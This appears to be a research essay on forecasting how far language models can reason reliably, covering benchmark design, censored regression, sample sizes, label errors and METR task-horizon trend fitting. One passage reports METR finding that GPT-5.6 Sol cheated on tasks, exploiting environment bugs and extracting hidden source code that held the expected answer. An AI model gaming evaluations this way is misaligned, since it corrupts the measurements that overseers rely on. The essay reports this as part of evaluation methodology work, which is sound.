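| Relay-Bench, tools allowed | Subproblems | 43.3% overall | GPT-5.5 | Early 2026 | Mixed chains of 2 to 13 |

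The depths in the last column for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are not comparable because they measure different tasks. GPT-5's depth counts additions from a list, while GPT-5.5's counts levels of a branching proof whose rules the model must find for itself. This difference explains why depth rises from 5 in 2023 to 2,176 in August 2025, then falls by 99% to below 20 in early 2026.

Other rows can't be compared because the early entries show where the test stopped, which may be above or below what the best models of the time could do. The rows also use different success rates. If errors were independent, Qwen3-32B's 15 turns at 50% would be only about 5 turns at 80%.

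Even a single test can give very different depths for the same model. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) tested five models on three kinds of task, at depths from 5 to 50. The Claude model made its first error at step 17.7 on average in one kind of task and at step 4.3 in another. In the second kind, 1,953 of 2,000 attempts failed, and only Claude had any sustained success, mostly at depth 5. Comparing an older model on the harder task with a newer one on the easier task could therefore show a fourfold improvement even if the models were equally good.

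### The same test on several generations

The five reasoning-model results on the running sum share a unit and a success rate, so they are the closest thing in the table to a time series. However, they cover only about seven months, and the results did not improve steadily. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 did worse than Claude 4 Sonnet, although their documentation came out later. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were documented in the same month, but their results differ by a factor of nearly six. A growth rate based on these models would depend heavily on which developer's model represented each date.

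ProLong contains one better-matched pair, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which are the same size and come from successive generations. A forecaster could work out a reliable depth for each from the released answers, but Qwen3.5's many unfinished runs would make the newer model's advantage in reasoning look larger than it is.

Longer series of models exist for accuracy than for reliable depth. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tested six Gemini models on the same 428 questions, divided into nine subtests modelled on a human intelligence test. Compared with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the odds of a correct answer were 1.7 times as high for 1.5 Pro, 5.4 times for 2.5 Flash, 10 times for 2.5 Pro, 32 times for 3.0 Flash and over 50 times for 3.1 Pro.

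By these figures, going from a Pro model to the next generation's Flash, the lighter version, roughly tripled the odds both times. Going from Flash to Pro within each of the first two generations less than doubled them. This pattern is surprisingly regular, but it comes from three generations of one company's models, and the overall figure doesn't show the large differences between subtests. The models came close to mastering algebra problems presented as text much sooner than they improved on equivalent problems presented as pictures, and they made little progress at spotting what was missing from an image. Four other subtests use sequences of 2 to 1,600 items, so they could in principle be used to estimate the length each model handles reliably, but with only 18 questions per subtest the estimate would be rough.

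*FinSheet-Bench* (2026), a test of questions about financial spreadsheets, shows a much less even pattern. GPT-4o scored 54.1%, while GPT-5.2 scored 57.7% without reasoning and 80.4% with it. Google's models rose from 50.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 78.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, then gained less than four points over the next two releases. The Google comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well, because the move from Flash to Pro changed more than the use of reasoning.

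Gains within the GPT-5 series look steady on *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a set of logic puzzles that need many steps. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 solved 18 of 300 puzzles (6.0%), GPT-5.1 solved 23 (7.7%) and GPT-5.2 solved 28 (9.3%). A difference of ten puzzles could easily be luck. Across all the models tested, the benchmark shows a sudden acceleration from late 2025. Comparing two models released a few months apart could therefore suggest slow or very rapid progress, depending on the pair.

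Some abilities have stalled or got worse between releases. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* found that, on 50 long proofs with parts hidden, GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.2 on one measure of accuracy but scored half as high as GPT-5.2 on the strict measure, though the small sample makes the size of that drop uncertain. *BilliardPhys-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning about moving billiard balls, found that GPT-5.4 was better than GPT-5.2 at predicting the final state but still poor at working out the events along the way. Those intermediate events may be more relevant than the final state to a forecast about long chains of reasoning.

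Keeping the test the same across model generations is hard. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 101 models on freshly generated problems, but adjusted problem size to each model's output limit. This is fair to models that can't write long answers, but a newer model with a higher limit may face harder problems than its predecessor. The paper also found that overall accuracy without tools fell by 16.8% for GPT-5 and 44% for GPT-5-nano. If only some generations were allowed tools, a comparison could therefore show a large change in reasoning where there was none.

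It can be hard to know which model is being tested. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) point out in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* that OpenAI describes GPT-5 as a system that includes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, so two runs of "GPT-5" might use different models. Even with the same prompt and settings, newer models may reason for longer by default. On *BilliardPhys-Bench*, GPT-5.5 used about eight times as many tokens as GPT-5.4. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning between generations may come from using more tokens.

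### Larger models, written reasoning and training

The growth in depth has at least three sources, and a forecast needs to know which of them can continue.

Model size helps. In the running-sum test with one word per turn, larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though smaller ones could also do each step. *R-HORIZON* found a similar pattern in two related reasoning models. The 7-billion-parameter model typically made its errors 4,000 to 6,000 tokens into its reasoning, and the 32-billion-parameter model at 8,000 to 10,000. But size did very little when a model had to add a whole list without writing anything down. The largest model that Sinha and colleagues tested this way was about 30 times the size of Qwen3-32B, and it still couldn't handle more than six words.

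Written reasoning made a far bigger difference on that task, and the extra tokens alone didn't explain the benefit. Sinha and colleagues sampled many direct answers from a Gemma3 model, using as many tokens as a written chain of thought would take, and chose the most common answer. Accuracy improved only slightly. On *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at its highest reasoning effort as it did with none. The multiplier is so large because the baseline was tiny. No model solved more than 27% of the 300 puzzles, so GPT-5.2 must have solved just one without reasoning. Still, reasoning added 80 puzzles within a single model, far more than the ten separating GPT-5 from GPT-5.2.

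Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reaches a similar conclusion using tasks measured by how long they take people. The length of task that models can complete without a chain of thought has grown about half as fast as METR's original trend for agents that can reason in writing. The two trends separate after GPT-4, and Redwood Research attributes most of the progress since then to written reasoning.

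Models have also improved at reasoning without writing out their steps. On Redwood Research's questions about linked facts, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% of two-fact questions and 7% of three-fact questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. These two models come from different developers, and Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so the researchers had to use a workaround. The prompts also included the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no useful information but apparently give the model more room to compute. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's two-fact score was 46%, so its reliable depth at a 50% success rate would drop below two.

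Training is the third source. DeepSeek-R1's lead over DeepSeek-V3 combines the effects of writing out the reasoning and of being trained to do it well. Models without such training also handled longer lists when the researchers prompted them to reason in writing, so training can't explain the whole gap. The reasoning models handled even longer lists, which suggests that training explains a good part of it.

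An experiment in *R-HORIZON* isolates training better. The researchers took a 7-billion-parameter model that already reasoned in writing and trained it with reinforcement learning on different sets of mathematics problems. These are its scores on MATH500, a set of problems easier than those of the AIME:

| Training | Single problems | Chains of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 93.6% | 11.8% |
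| Single problems | 95.6% | 8.4% |
| Chains of two | 95.4% | 21.4% |
| Chains of four | 94.6% | 50.6% |

Training on chains of four problems more than quadrupled the score on chains of eight. The same training also made the model better at mathematics, raising its score on single problems from the 2024 AIME from 48.3% to 62.9%, though its score on single MATH500 problems was already too high to rise much. This improvement is unlikely to explain most of the gain on long chains, because ordinary training on single problems also raised the AIME score to 57.9%, yet the score on chains of eight fell slightly. Models trained on chains also spent fewer tokens on each problem, which may have helped them reach the end of the chain.

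This supports the expectation that depth will keep growing, because developers can apparently increase it by choosing suitable training problems. It also makes past growth a less reliable guide to future growth. A developer that starts training on long chains could produce a sudden rise in depth, while one that already does so would have less to gain.

### How regular the growth has been

Reliable depth has almost certainly grown. Tests with very different weaknesses support this, and even the repeated accuracy tests, which measure depth only indirectly, mostly show newer models doing better. The regressions are real but limited to particular tasks, and one of them is based on 50 problems.

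The evidence that the growth has been regular is much weaker. The best of it is the even steps between Gemini generations, on a test that mixes vocabulary and picture puzzles with reasoning. On the running sum, which is closer to what a depth forecast needs, models from the same few months differ several-fold. No series described here measures reliable depth on unchanged problems across three or more generations from the same developer, and until someone publishes one, claims of a steady rate deserve little confidence.

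Much of the growth seems to have come in a jump when models began to reason in writing and developers began to train them for it. DeepSeek's running-sum result rose from under 4 to over 100 between two models whose reports are a month apart, and spreadsheet accuracy rose by more than 20 points when GPT-5.2's reasoning was switched on. Progress continued after the jump, at least on the running sum, where GPT-5 later reached roughly 20 times the length that DeepSeek-R1 had passed. But fitting one curve to models from before and after the jump would count a one-time change as part of the normal rate of growth.

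## Handling benchmarks that are too shallow or already solved

A depth test can measure reliable depth only between its shallowest and deepest problems. ProofWriter and PrOntoQA stop at about five steps. If a model still meets the required success rate there, its reliable depth is at least five and could be much higher. Statisticians call such a value censored. A forecaster who enters it in a trend as exactly 5 may underestimate the model, and this problem grows as models improve because more of them reach the test's deepest level.

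### How a ceiling distorts a trend

Suppose reliable depth doubles every year, and a researcher tests one new model a year on problems that stop at depth 10. These numbers are invented:

| Year | True reliable depth | Recorded depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 16 | 10 |
| 4 | 32 | 10 |

An ordinary straight-line fit to the logarithms of the recorded depths gives a doubling time of about 20 months instead of 12. The line predicts a depth of about 30 in year 6, although the year-4 model had already passed 30 and the true year-6 value would be 128.

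Leaving out the last two models would give the right answer here, but only because the invented data contain no noise. Suppose two models both have a true depth of 9.5, but by chance one scores 9 and the other passes the top level. Dropping every model that reaches the ceiling removes only the higher-scoring one, which also flattens the trend.

A benchmark can also start too deep. If a model is at chance on the shallowest problems, its reliable depth is below that level, but the result doesn't show how far below. For example, if the same five models take a test that runs from depth 4 to depth 40, the year-0 model fails at depth 4. The result supports only an entry of "below 4" for that model. Entering 4 stretches the fitted doubling time to 15 months, while entering 1 shortens it to 10.

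Censored regression uses these bounds without pretending that they are measurements. It looks for the line that makes the whole record most probable. A measured depth favours lines that pass close to it. A model at the ceiling favours any line that makes a depth above the ceiling likely, however far above. Let y be the logarithm of depth, t the release date, a + bt the line and σ the scatter around it. With φ and Φ for the normal density and cumulative probability, the quantity to maximise is the sum of:

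- log[φ((y − a − bt)/σ)/σ] for each measured model,
- log[1 − Φ((c − a − bt)/σ)] for each model at a ceiling c, and
- log Φ((f − a − bt)/σ) for each model below a floor f.

In the invented series, a line with a 12-month doubling time passes through the three measured points and lies well above 10 in years 3 and 4, so it is consistent with all the data.

Censored regression assumes that growth above the ceiling follows the same line as growth below it, so it can't detect a slowdown there. True depths of 2, 4, 8, 11 and 12 would have produced the same record, and the regression would still give an estimate of one doubling every 12 months. Once most recent models are at the ceiling, a forecaster needs harder problems.

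Reporting a result as "at least" or "below" a value is often enough. DeepSeek's reachable length on the running-sum task rose from under 4 words to over 100. Both figures are bounds, but they are far enough apart to establish at least a 25-fold increase.

### How quickly tests run out

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their own models on 52 benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as saturated if any of these models had reached 80% accuracy, and 27 were. The other 25 were mostly new, with 15 from 2025 and eight from 2024. They conclude that models had surpassed nearly all benchmarks released before 2025. That seems too strong, since ten of the unsolved benchmarks were from 2024 or earlier, so models had solved at most 27 of the 37 released before 2025.

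They also found that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. This is unfortunate for anyone interested in high reliability, because going from 80% to 99% accuracy cuts the error rate twentyfold, and a developer that stops reporting the benchmark at 80% publishes none of that progress.

Models may saturate a benchmark because they have become better at reasoning or because the questions leaked into their training data, and Deveci and Ataman say that nobody generally knows which. Scores often drop when developers move to a harder benchmark, so a forecaster who joined the old series to the new one would mistake the drop for a loss of ability.

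### METR's suite at its limit

METR's task suite is the best-documented case of a benchmark running out of hard tasks. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Fithian puts the share of tasks without valid measured times at 29% across the whole suite, so the human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which are the ones needed to measure the strongest models. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would change a task horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

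METR fits a curve to each model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model solves most of the longest tasks in this suite, the crossing point lies beyond them, so the value used in the trend is an extrapolation and may be too high as well as too low.

Confidence intervals show this happening. Claude Opus 4.5's task horizon was estimated at 320 minutes, with an upper bound 2.3 times as high. On the previous suite, which had 14 long tasks instead of 31, the upper bound was 4.4 times the estimate, so the additional tasks helped a great deal. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already calls the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". For Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*,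 points out that this estimate was twice the previous leader's and nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. In May, METR added its warning about values above 16 hours.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, were even less certain. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating from it than from any public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated its task horizon in three ways:

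| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% task horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. If task horizons double every four months, that gap equals a year and a half of progress, and it comes entirely from the choice of scoring rule. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which explains the implausibly high upper bound of 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

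METR considers none of the three values robust. Based on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend, METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its rivals. The 11.3-hour figure is best read as a cautious estimate, because the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. The figure of over 270 hours includes full credit for work the model did not do. A forecaster could leave GPT-5.6 Sol out of the main fit, then check how much each of the three values changes the result. Using 71 hours as a compromise would be a mistake, since it has the widest interval.

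The November update from Kinniment and colleagues has since extended the range with longer tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities continue to improve exponentially. The update also adds more open-ended tasks, such as scoring philosophical arguments, at which the models did worse than people. These tasks bring a new difficulty because a program can't easily grade them.

Moving to a larger suite also changes the estimates for the same models. When METR moved to its January suite, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer available. Anyone who compares an old model's score on the old suite with a new model's score on the new one will mistake some of this shift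 for progress.

### How many problems a 99% claim needs

Even a test with plenty of hard problems can run out in another way, by having too few problems at each depth to support a high success rate. Suppose a model solves n independent problems without a failure. If its true success rate were p, the chance of such a run would be p^n. To claim a rate of at least p with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

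n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

Showing 95% reliability with 95% confidence requires 59 straight successes. Showing 99% reliability requires 299, and 99.9% requires 2,995. A single failure raises the requirement for 99% to 473 problems. A perfect score on 200 problems supports a claim of only about 98.5% reliability.

These tests are also hard to pass. A model that is right exactly 99% of the time has only a 5% chance of solving 299 problems without an error, and one that is right 99.9% of the time would pass about three times in four. So a failed test is weak evidence that a model is below 99%.

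Correcting for guessing requires even more straight successes. On a test with two possible answers, a corrected score of 99% corresponds to an accuracy of 99.5%, which takes 598 straight successes to establish. ProLong has 200 queries at each depth, so a perfect result at one depth would support a corrected score of only about 97%.

Rerunning the same problems does not replace adding new ones. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had even odds on each mixed task, six runs of one task would be worth only about as much as single runs of 1.4 separate tasks for estimating the overall success rate.

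A forecaster can use fewer problems by fitting one curve across all depths, because results at depths 8 and 12 then help estimate the success rate at depth 10. But this relies on the curve having the right shape near 99% success, where failures are too rare to check the shape well.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

A test with 2% of its labels wrong can't confirm 99% reliability, however many problems it contains, because a model that reasons perfectly will score 98%. Among 299 problems from such a test, about six would have wrong labels, and the chance that none would is roughly 1 in 400.

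In principle a researcher could correct for the bad labels. If a fraction e of the labels on a two-answer test are wrong at random, and a model scores A, its true success rate is:

(A − e) / (1 − 2e)

But the result is very sensitive to the label error rate, e. A score of 98% implies a true rate of 100% if 2% of the labels are wrong, 99% if 1% are wrong, and 98% if none are. If e is near 2%, estimating it to within half a percentage point would require checking about 3,000 randomly chosen labels by hand.

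Checking only the problems where the model's answer differs from the answer key takes much less work. For a nearly perfect model on 299 problems, that would be around six to ten cases. This check misses any problem where the model's answer matches an incorrect key, which should be rare unless both errors have the same cause, such as ambiguous wording.

Hand-built tests need an audit like this. In its January revision, METR removed 15 of its 170 original tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, usually because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to exploit or the scoring had errors. These changes covered nearly a third of the original suite, though METR doesn't say how many of the flaws had affected a model's score.

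### Remedies and their costs

Problem generators solve several of these difficulties at once, since 598 problems with known answers take little more work to produce than 200. In BeyondBench, Srivastava and colleagues also run solver programs on constraint puzzles to make sure that each has a solution, and they accept any valid answer when there are several. The independent solver check is worth the effort because a bug in a generator can make thousands of labels wrong in the same way.

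Srivastava and colleagues say that each of their tasks has more than 10^15 possible versions, and they estimate a less than one in a thousand chance that a given problem already appears in a training set. This protects against memorised answers, but not against training on other puzzles of the same kind, which the researchers regard as genuine learning.

Generated problems can be made arbitrarily deep, but in practice the model's output limit caps their depth. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks is moved between pegs, takes 2^n − 1 moves with n disks. At the 12 tokens per move that Srivastava and colleagues assume, eight disks need 3,060 tokens and ten need 12,276, not counting any reasoning. Twenty disks would need about 12.6 million. Unbranched chains reach the limit later, because their length grows only in proportion to their depth.

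BeyondBench fits problem size to each model's output limit, so each model has its own ceiling, and a model with a small limit may reach its ceiling while still reasoning well. Censored regression can account for this if the researcher records each model's ceiling along with its score.

Another remedy is to report time horizons at several success rates from the same data. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to claims that Claude Mythos Preview had broken METR's graph, arguing that the suite was exhausted only at a 50% success rate, with plenty of headroom at 80% and more at 95%. This is correct but incomplete. If errors were independent, as the simple model assumes, a 16-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to about five hours at 80% and a little over one hour at 95%, both well within the range of task lengths the suite covers. METR expects the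 trend at higher success rates to resemble those at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other, but it has not measured this. Estimating horizons at higher success rates also requires a larger sample.

Generated problems may become less representative of useful work, and this drawback is the hardest to measure. A generator that adds depth usually keeps everything else the same. The premises are complete, the rules have a few fixed forms, and there is one question with a definite answer. Few jobs contain a 200-step deduction of that sort. Real tasks vary in many ways besides depth, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code for running finished models. One easy precaution is to test each new model on a small, fixed set of real tasks along with the generated ones. If the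 depth that models can handle on generated problems keeps doubling for several generations but their results on real tasks barely improve, the depth trend is probably no longer informative about work.

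## Fitting a growth curve and testing it on later models

No published series of reliable depths is long enough to fit a curve to, so the examples here use execution lengths, METR's task horizons and indexes that combine several benchmarks. Anyone who builds a depth series will face the same choices about models, units and curves, and those choices can change a forecast far more than sampling error does.

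### Choosing the models

Analysts usually fit trends only to frontier models, because the small, cheap models released alongside them would obscure the trend. They should define "frontier" before they see the results. Otherwise they can too easily exclude a disappointing model and get a steeper line.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report by the research institute Epoch AI, tries four rules. The first keeps every model that beat all earlier releases. The second keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third turns the records into a daily series by carrying the best score forward until a new model beats it. The fourth instead draws a straight line between records, so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress. The report's main conclusions held under all four rules.

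The usual choice of keeping only record-setting models favours lucky scores. A model that overperforms by chance enters the series and can keep out a slightly better successor that scored as expected. If every measurement were equally noisy, this would mostly raise the whole line. But METR's estimates are much noisier for recent models than for old ones, so luck probably raises the recent end more and makes the trend look a little too steep.

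### The unit decides the shape

In ProLong, the median prompt grows from 2,543 tokens at depth 10 to 62,071 at depth 22. That is a 24-fold increase over 12 levels, or a doubling every 2.6 levels. Suppose the best model gained two levels of reliable depth every year:

| Year | Reliable depth | Growth in depth | Median prompt at that depth (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 2,543 |
| 1 | 12 | 20% | 4,939 |
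| 2 | 14 | 17% | 8,319 |
| 3 | 16 | 14% | 17,059 |
| 4 | 18 | 13% | 26,037 |
| 5 | 20 | 11% | 45,870 |
| 6 | 22 | 10% | 62,071 |

For the same models, progress is linear when measured by depth, slowing when measured by the logarithm of depth, and exponential when measured by problem size, which doubles about every 16 months. A claim that reasoning is "growing exponentially" therefore means little without a stated measure.

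Exponential growth in depth itself would be a far stronger claim. At 2.6 levels per doubling of prompt length, going from depth 20 to depth 40 would make the median prompt about 200 times longer, or more than nine million tokens. The largest context window among the models Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested is one million tokens. On branching problems like these, reliable depth can't double many times before the prompt exceeds the context window.

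Accuracy per step rises more and more slowly even when execution length keeps doubling. Sinha and colleagues calculate that for execution length at a 50% success rate to double every period, accuracy per step after t periods has to equal 2^(−1/2^t). That gives 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96% for t = 0 to 4.

A forecaster interested in unattended work should probably measure a branching proof by its number of inferences, because that is closer to the amount of work done than depth is. In an unbranched chain the two measures are equal, so either can be used.

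Human working time has the same problem. In their reanalysis of METR's tasks, Nguyen and Fithian find that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute task horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so they cover the same distance on METR's logarithmic plot.

### Why a 45-day doubling time isn't a trend

The growth rate calculated from the execution lengths already described depends on the starting model. DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, could add up over 100 numbers, and GPT-5, released on 7 August, could add up over 2,100. That is 4.4 doublings in 199 days, or one every 45 days. Starting from Claude 4 Sonnet, which reached 432 in May, gives a doubling every 34 days, or every 33 days using GPT-5's exact figure of 2,176.

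If these rates continue for a year, the forecast for August 2026 is about 580,000 steps at the slower rate and about 3.6 million at the faster one. Even at two tokens per step, 580,000 steps would overflow a million-token context.

A line always fits two points exactly, so the fit can't be used to estimate its own error. Other pairs of models from the same test give some idea of that error. The doubling time is 88 days from DeepSeek-R1 to Grok 4, which reached 384 steps in July 2025, and 12 days from Grok 4 to GPT-5. Between Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4, the length fell.

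Each pair also compares different developers. If DeepSeek was behind OpenAI all along, a line from a DeepSeek model to a later OpenAI model would slope upwards even if neither company had improved. The figures at both ends are also lower bounds. If DeepSeek-R1 could manage 200 steps, the 45-day doubling time would become 59 days, and if GPT-5 could manage twice its reported length, it would become 37. These results show that the best execution length rose a great deal in 2025, but they can't establish how fast it rose.

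### Comparing curves on data they haven't seen

A linear curve rises by the same amount every year. An exponential curve grows by the same factor every year, so it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A piecewise curve grows at one rate up to a break and at another after it. A saturating curve grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off.

Over a short period, exponential growth can be almost impossible to tell apart from growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical paper on runaway AI progress, considers a quantity that currently grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, but whose growth rate rises with its size. Each doubling takes 24% less time than the one before. The first takes 3.94 months, only 17 days less than under a plain exponential, which is too small a difference to detect with a handful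 of models. Yet this curve reaches infinity after 16.65 months, when the exponential would have grown 13-fold. If the first doubling instead takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 19 months, so forecasters who quote a doubling time for such a curve need to state whether it describes the current growth rate or the length of the first doubling.

Choosing the curve that best fits past data is unreliable, because a curve with more parameters nearly always fits better. Epoch AI therefore scores curves on later models. It fits each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, predicts the later data, then adds one more observation and repeats. It decided in advance to rank the curves by their average error over the six months after each cutoff.

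They compared eight curves: a single straight line, a line with one possible break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that bend upwards. They found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures: Epoch AI's general capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's task horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate lines for the two types of model did best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

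The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It uses WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives models five attempts and no external tools, and a single straight line predicted it best. This may be a real exception, since developers haven't focused their training on such restricted conditions. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be easy to miss.

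The evidence for acceleration is good, but it doesn't show which curve to extrapolate. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well as the separate lines, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. None of the eight curves levels off, so the comparison didn't test for saturation. The best-performing curve also depends on hindsight, because nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024.

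The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use the problems for reinforcement learning. The same is true of depth puzzles, so reliable depth might accelerate for the same reason, without a similar acceleration in work that is harder to check.

### Did METR's trend break in 2024?

METR's task horizons seem to grow faster from 2024. A line with a break fits them better than a single line, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. Researchers disagree about whether the break has a definite date and a known cause.

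The estimated date of the break is not very stable. When analysts refit the series many times, leaving out a random fifth of the models each time, half of the estimates fall between late February and early May 2024, but about one in twenty falls at the start of 2023 or earlier. Most of the estimated dates come before o1-preview, and several models that don't reason at length before answering seem to be on the faster line, so written reasoning can't easily explain the whole change. Developers may have started using more reinforcement learning before they released anything called a reasoning model, but they publish too little about their training for anyone to confirm this.

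Epoch AI's preferred fit groups the models by type instead of date, so it doesn't require choosing a date when the trend changed. The fit still can't show what caused the change because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer all arrived within a few months of one another.

A common way to look for breaks in a trend is a Chow scan. For each model's release date, the analyst fits one line to the models before it and another to those after, then measures how much better the two lines fit than a single line. The analyst places the break at the date with the greatest improvement. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' research judgement with that of human experts, used this method on models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, requiring at least three models on each side, and found a break in December 2025.

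Scans of this kind find breaks too readily because the standard significance test assumes that the analyst chose one date in advance, while the scan tries many and keeps the best. A forecaster can correct for this by simulating hundreds of series with no break, running the same scan on each, and checking how often it finds an improvement in fit at least as large as the one in the real data.

The uneven scale of human time seems unlikely to have produced a false break. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability from its successes and failures, and after rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's original horizons. A bend in METR's plot should therefore appear on the ability scale too. The speed-up is probably real, but its date and cause are not well established.

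### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the 15 record-setting models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

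That comparison is less impressive than it looks, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't fair. They minimised errors in the task horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. Without the logarithm, a 10% miss on a 160-minute horizon counts as much as predicting 20 minutes for a model whose horizon is 4 minutes, so the S-curve mainly has to match the last few models. They also scored the curve on the same data they used to fit it.

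The simple S-curve predicted later models poorly. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's estimates for the best models of summer 2025 were around two hours, so an inflection point there would imply a ceiling of about four hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released the following February, is 12 hours. Part of the gap comes from METR's change of task suite, but even the lower end of the estimate's interval is 5 hours.

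Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, in which overall capability is the product of base ability and reasoning, each following its own S-curve. The inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's predictions are much the same as those of METR's exponential until about July 2026, and then they flatten. METR's original series stops at models released in April 2026, too early to distinguish the two curves. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update showed some capabilities still improving exponentially, which is some evidence against a plateau.

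They also prove that multiplying several staggered S-curves can produce a long period of rapid growth. As an approximation, if k technologies each have an inflection point α apart, capability at time x between the first and last of these points is

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives a growth rate of k − x/α. With four technologies, the rate falls from about 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0 as each one matures. On a logarithmic plot, growth should therefore slow gradually long before it stops. METR's series bent upwards instead, which requires a new advance to arrive partway through, as reasoning does in Ge and colleagues' fitted model. The forecast depends on whether another advance of that size is coming, and they agree that we can't tell from the data.

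### Resampling tasks and models

The forecaster can use a bootstrap to estimate how much the curve's slope depends on the particular data. This means drawing a random sample from the data with replacement, refitting the curve, and repeating the process thousands of times. The spread of the resulting slopes gives an interval for the slope.

Both the tasks and the models need resampling, because different tasks would have changed every model's score and a different set of releases would have changed the fitted line. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a paper on whether companies will build software instead of buying it, estimates that task horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days. Its projections resample the models 10,000 times but not the tasks, and the paper acknowledges that the resulting ranges leave out uncertainty about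 the task sample.

Related tasks should stay together in each draw, because a model that fails one will often fail the others. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and Nguyen and Fithian keep whole families together when testing predictions. Repeated runs of the same task are even more alike. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. In ProLong, two queries share each program, so resampling should draw whole programs. Treating the 200 queries at each depth as independent could make the interval too narrow.

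For each draw, the forecaster should recalculate every model's reliable depth before refitting the line. If the curve has a break, the forecaster should also choose the break date again for each draw, as *TasteVal* does. Otherwise the interval leaves out uncertainty about the date.

A bootstrap can't detect that the curve is wrong. Malo and colleagues' faster fit, which starts in 2023, reaches a task horizon of one working month (167 hours) in September 2027, with an interval from April 2027 to February 2028. Their slower fit, which starts in 2019, gets there 14 months later, in November 2028, so the choice of starting year shifts the date by more than the interval's 10-month width.

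### Testing an old trend on new models

A back-test measures how well a forecasting method would have worked in the past. The forecaster fits the trend only to older models, then scores its predictions on models released later. They must choose the selection rule, unit and curve before looking at the later models, or the test will be too easy.

Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to frontier models from 2023 and 2024, then compared it with the eight frontier models that followed. All eight did better than the trend predicted, and the median task horizon was 3.6 times the prediction. At a doubling time of 129 days, that is about eight months of progress.

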